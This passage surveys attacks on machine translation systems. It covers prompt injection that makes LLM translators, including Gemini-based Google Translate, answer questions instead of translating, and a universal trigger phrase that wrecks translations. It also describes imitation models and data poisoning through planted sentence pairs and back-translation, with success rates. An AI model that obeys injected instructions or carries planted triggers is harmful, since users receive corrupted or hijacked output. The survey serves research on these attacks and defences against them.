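By both measures, the general models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, were the easiest to distract from translating, even though each of their prompts contained four example translations. For the fine-tuned models, though, the measures conflict. If 95% of the outputs end with a question mark and the judge labels 26% as answers, at least 21% are in both groups. Few real answers end with a question mark, so the judge probably counted too many. It also labelled 6% or 7% of the outputs as answers when there was no attack.

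The JSON versions are also hard to interpret. Miceli-Barone and Sun write that these attacks tended to leave the systems "completely confused", producing neither translations nor answers. But for the simpler JSON version, their judge classed 62% of the outputs as translations, compared with 41% for the same attack in plain text.

Later work suggests that a warning in the prompt is not a reliable defence. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) examines ordinary inputs that happen to look like instructions, so no attacker is needed. Models often followed these inputs even when the prompt clearly separated them from the user's request. In most tasks, models were more easily distracted when the request came after the input. Researchers still use such warnings, for example in the prompt that *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026)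 uses to translate its test material.

In early 2026 the problem appeared in Google Translate. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* attributes it to Google's switch to its Gemini language models in late 2025. A Tumblr user had found that the service sometimes answered a question in Chinese if an English instruction followed it. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* describes a successful replication on 7 February. For one question, "Do you think you are conscious?", the service returned an English translation followed by "Yes" in brackets.

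According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), only the new "Advanced" mode was affected, and users could avoid the problem by switching back to "Classic". Some readers of the replication could not reproduce it on 10 February, while another reproduced it only with automatic language detection turned on. Google may have changed something in the meantime, or the behaviour may depend on the settings.

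In 2024 the commercial translators had been among the most resistant systems. The competition kept their names secret, so its results don't show whether Google Translate became more vulnerable. But the change fits the table, in which general language models did much worse than systems built to translate.

An attack that makes the system answer a question instead of translating it does not fit the template's required change well, because the output is not a translation. As in an omission attack, the correct output for x' differs from the correct output for x, here because it includes a translation of the attacker's instruction. Miceli-Barone and Sun therefore include that translation in their references.

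However, an attacker can ask for more than an answer. The "Yes" from Google Translate came after a correct translation, so it was a case of pushing, and an instruction could also ask for an omission. Prompt injection is therefore better understood as a means of attack than as a goal, although one of its uses, changing the task, fits none of the three categories.

### Other means that serve several goals

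Attackers can also prepare one phrase to use on many texts. Wallace and colleagues looked for a phrase, which they call a universal trigger, that would ruin the translation of any text they added it to. They used the same search as for the suffix dropper, but to raise the log-loss of the original translation instead of lowering it.

This search produced the German word "Siehe" (see), repeated seven times. With this phrase added to the end of English sentences, Systran's German translations had an average BLEU score of only 5.5 against its translations of the original sentences. Adding seven random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two trials, so the choice of tokens accounts for most of the damage. In one case, a remark about machine translation came out as a passage about manuscripts. This is an ordinary untargeted attack, except that it uses the same phrase on many sentences.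 The attacker doesn't have to search again for each sentence, but the phrase is conspicuous.

Imitation models help an attacker who lacks direct access to the target model. Wallace and colleagues sent about 4.5 million sentences to the commercial English-to-German translators and trained their own models on the translations. The imitations came within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals on news text, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that the data could cost as little as $10. They used the imitations to prepare flipped words, malicious nonsense, universal triggers and the suffix dropper, so the attacker's goal can't be inferred from the use of an imitation model.

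Some attacks would have worked without imitation. Inputs prepared on a model trained on human translations worked against Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those prepared on the imitation. A company can make imitation harder by returning slightly different translations, chosen to mislead a model that trains on them. When this defence was tested on a local model, the share of malicious nonsense that worked on the victim fell from 38% to 27% at the strongest setting. The defence also reduced the victim's translation quality somewhat and needed much more computation, since the system had to generate 100 alternatives for each sentence.

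In data poisoning, the attacker plants text where developers will collect it for training, and the damage appears later, when someone translates an ordinary sentence. In 2021, Xu and colleagues corrupted pairs of sentences and their translations, like those developers gather from the web. They reported success rates above 50% after poisoning as little as 0.006% of the training data, which would be 1,800 pairs for a system trained on 30 million.

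Wang and colleagues showed in the same year that the attacker doesn't need to supply translations. Developers often create extra training pairs by having a model translate target-language text back into the source language. An attacker can therefore plant sentences in the target language alone, and the developer's model will generate the matching source sentences. Wang and colleagues found that poisoned sentences making up 0.02% of the training set were enough.

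Both groups wanted the model to produce particular wrong translations, so their goals belong with the targeted attacks. But poisoning doesn't fit the usual notation, because the reader submits x itself rather than an altered version. The natural comparison text is what the same model would have produced without the poison. The source constraint applies instead to the training data, and the planted sentences must be few and ordinary enough to escape filtering.

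### The same goals in speech

Attackers have pursued several of these goals against speech systems. Carlini and Wagner made a speech recogniser transcribe one sentence as another. They also made it transcribe music as a chosen phrase, which is close to malicious nonsense, and transcribe nothing while someone was speaking, which amounts to omitting the whole input. Liu and colleagues made speech translators produce insults, a goal that concerns the overall meaning, as changing the sentiment does.

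Liu and colleagues found that a recording prepared against several output languages at once was more likely to produce the insult in other languages too. Here again, the goal is the same as for a single language, but the scope is wider because one recording can reach more listeners.

The source constraint is easier to satisfy in speech than in text, because quiet noise in a recording doesn't change the spoken words. If the output then contains an insult that nobody spoke, the insult is clearly an error.
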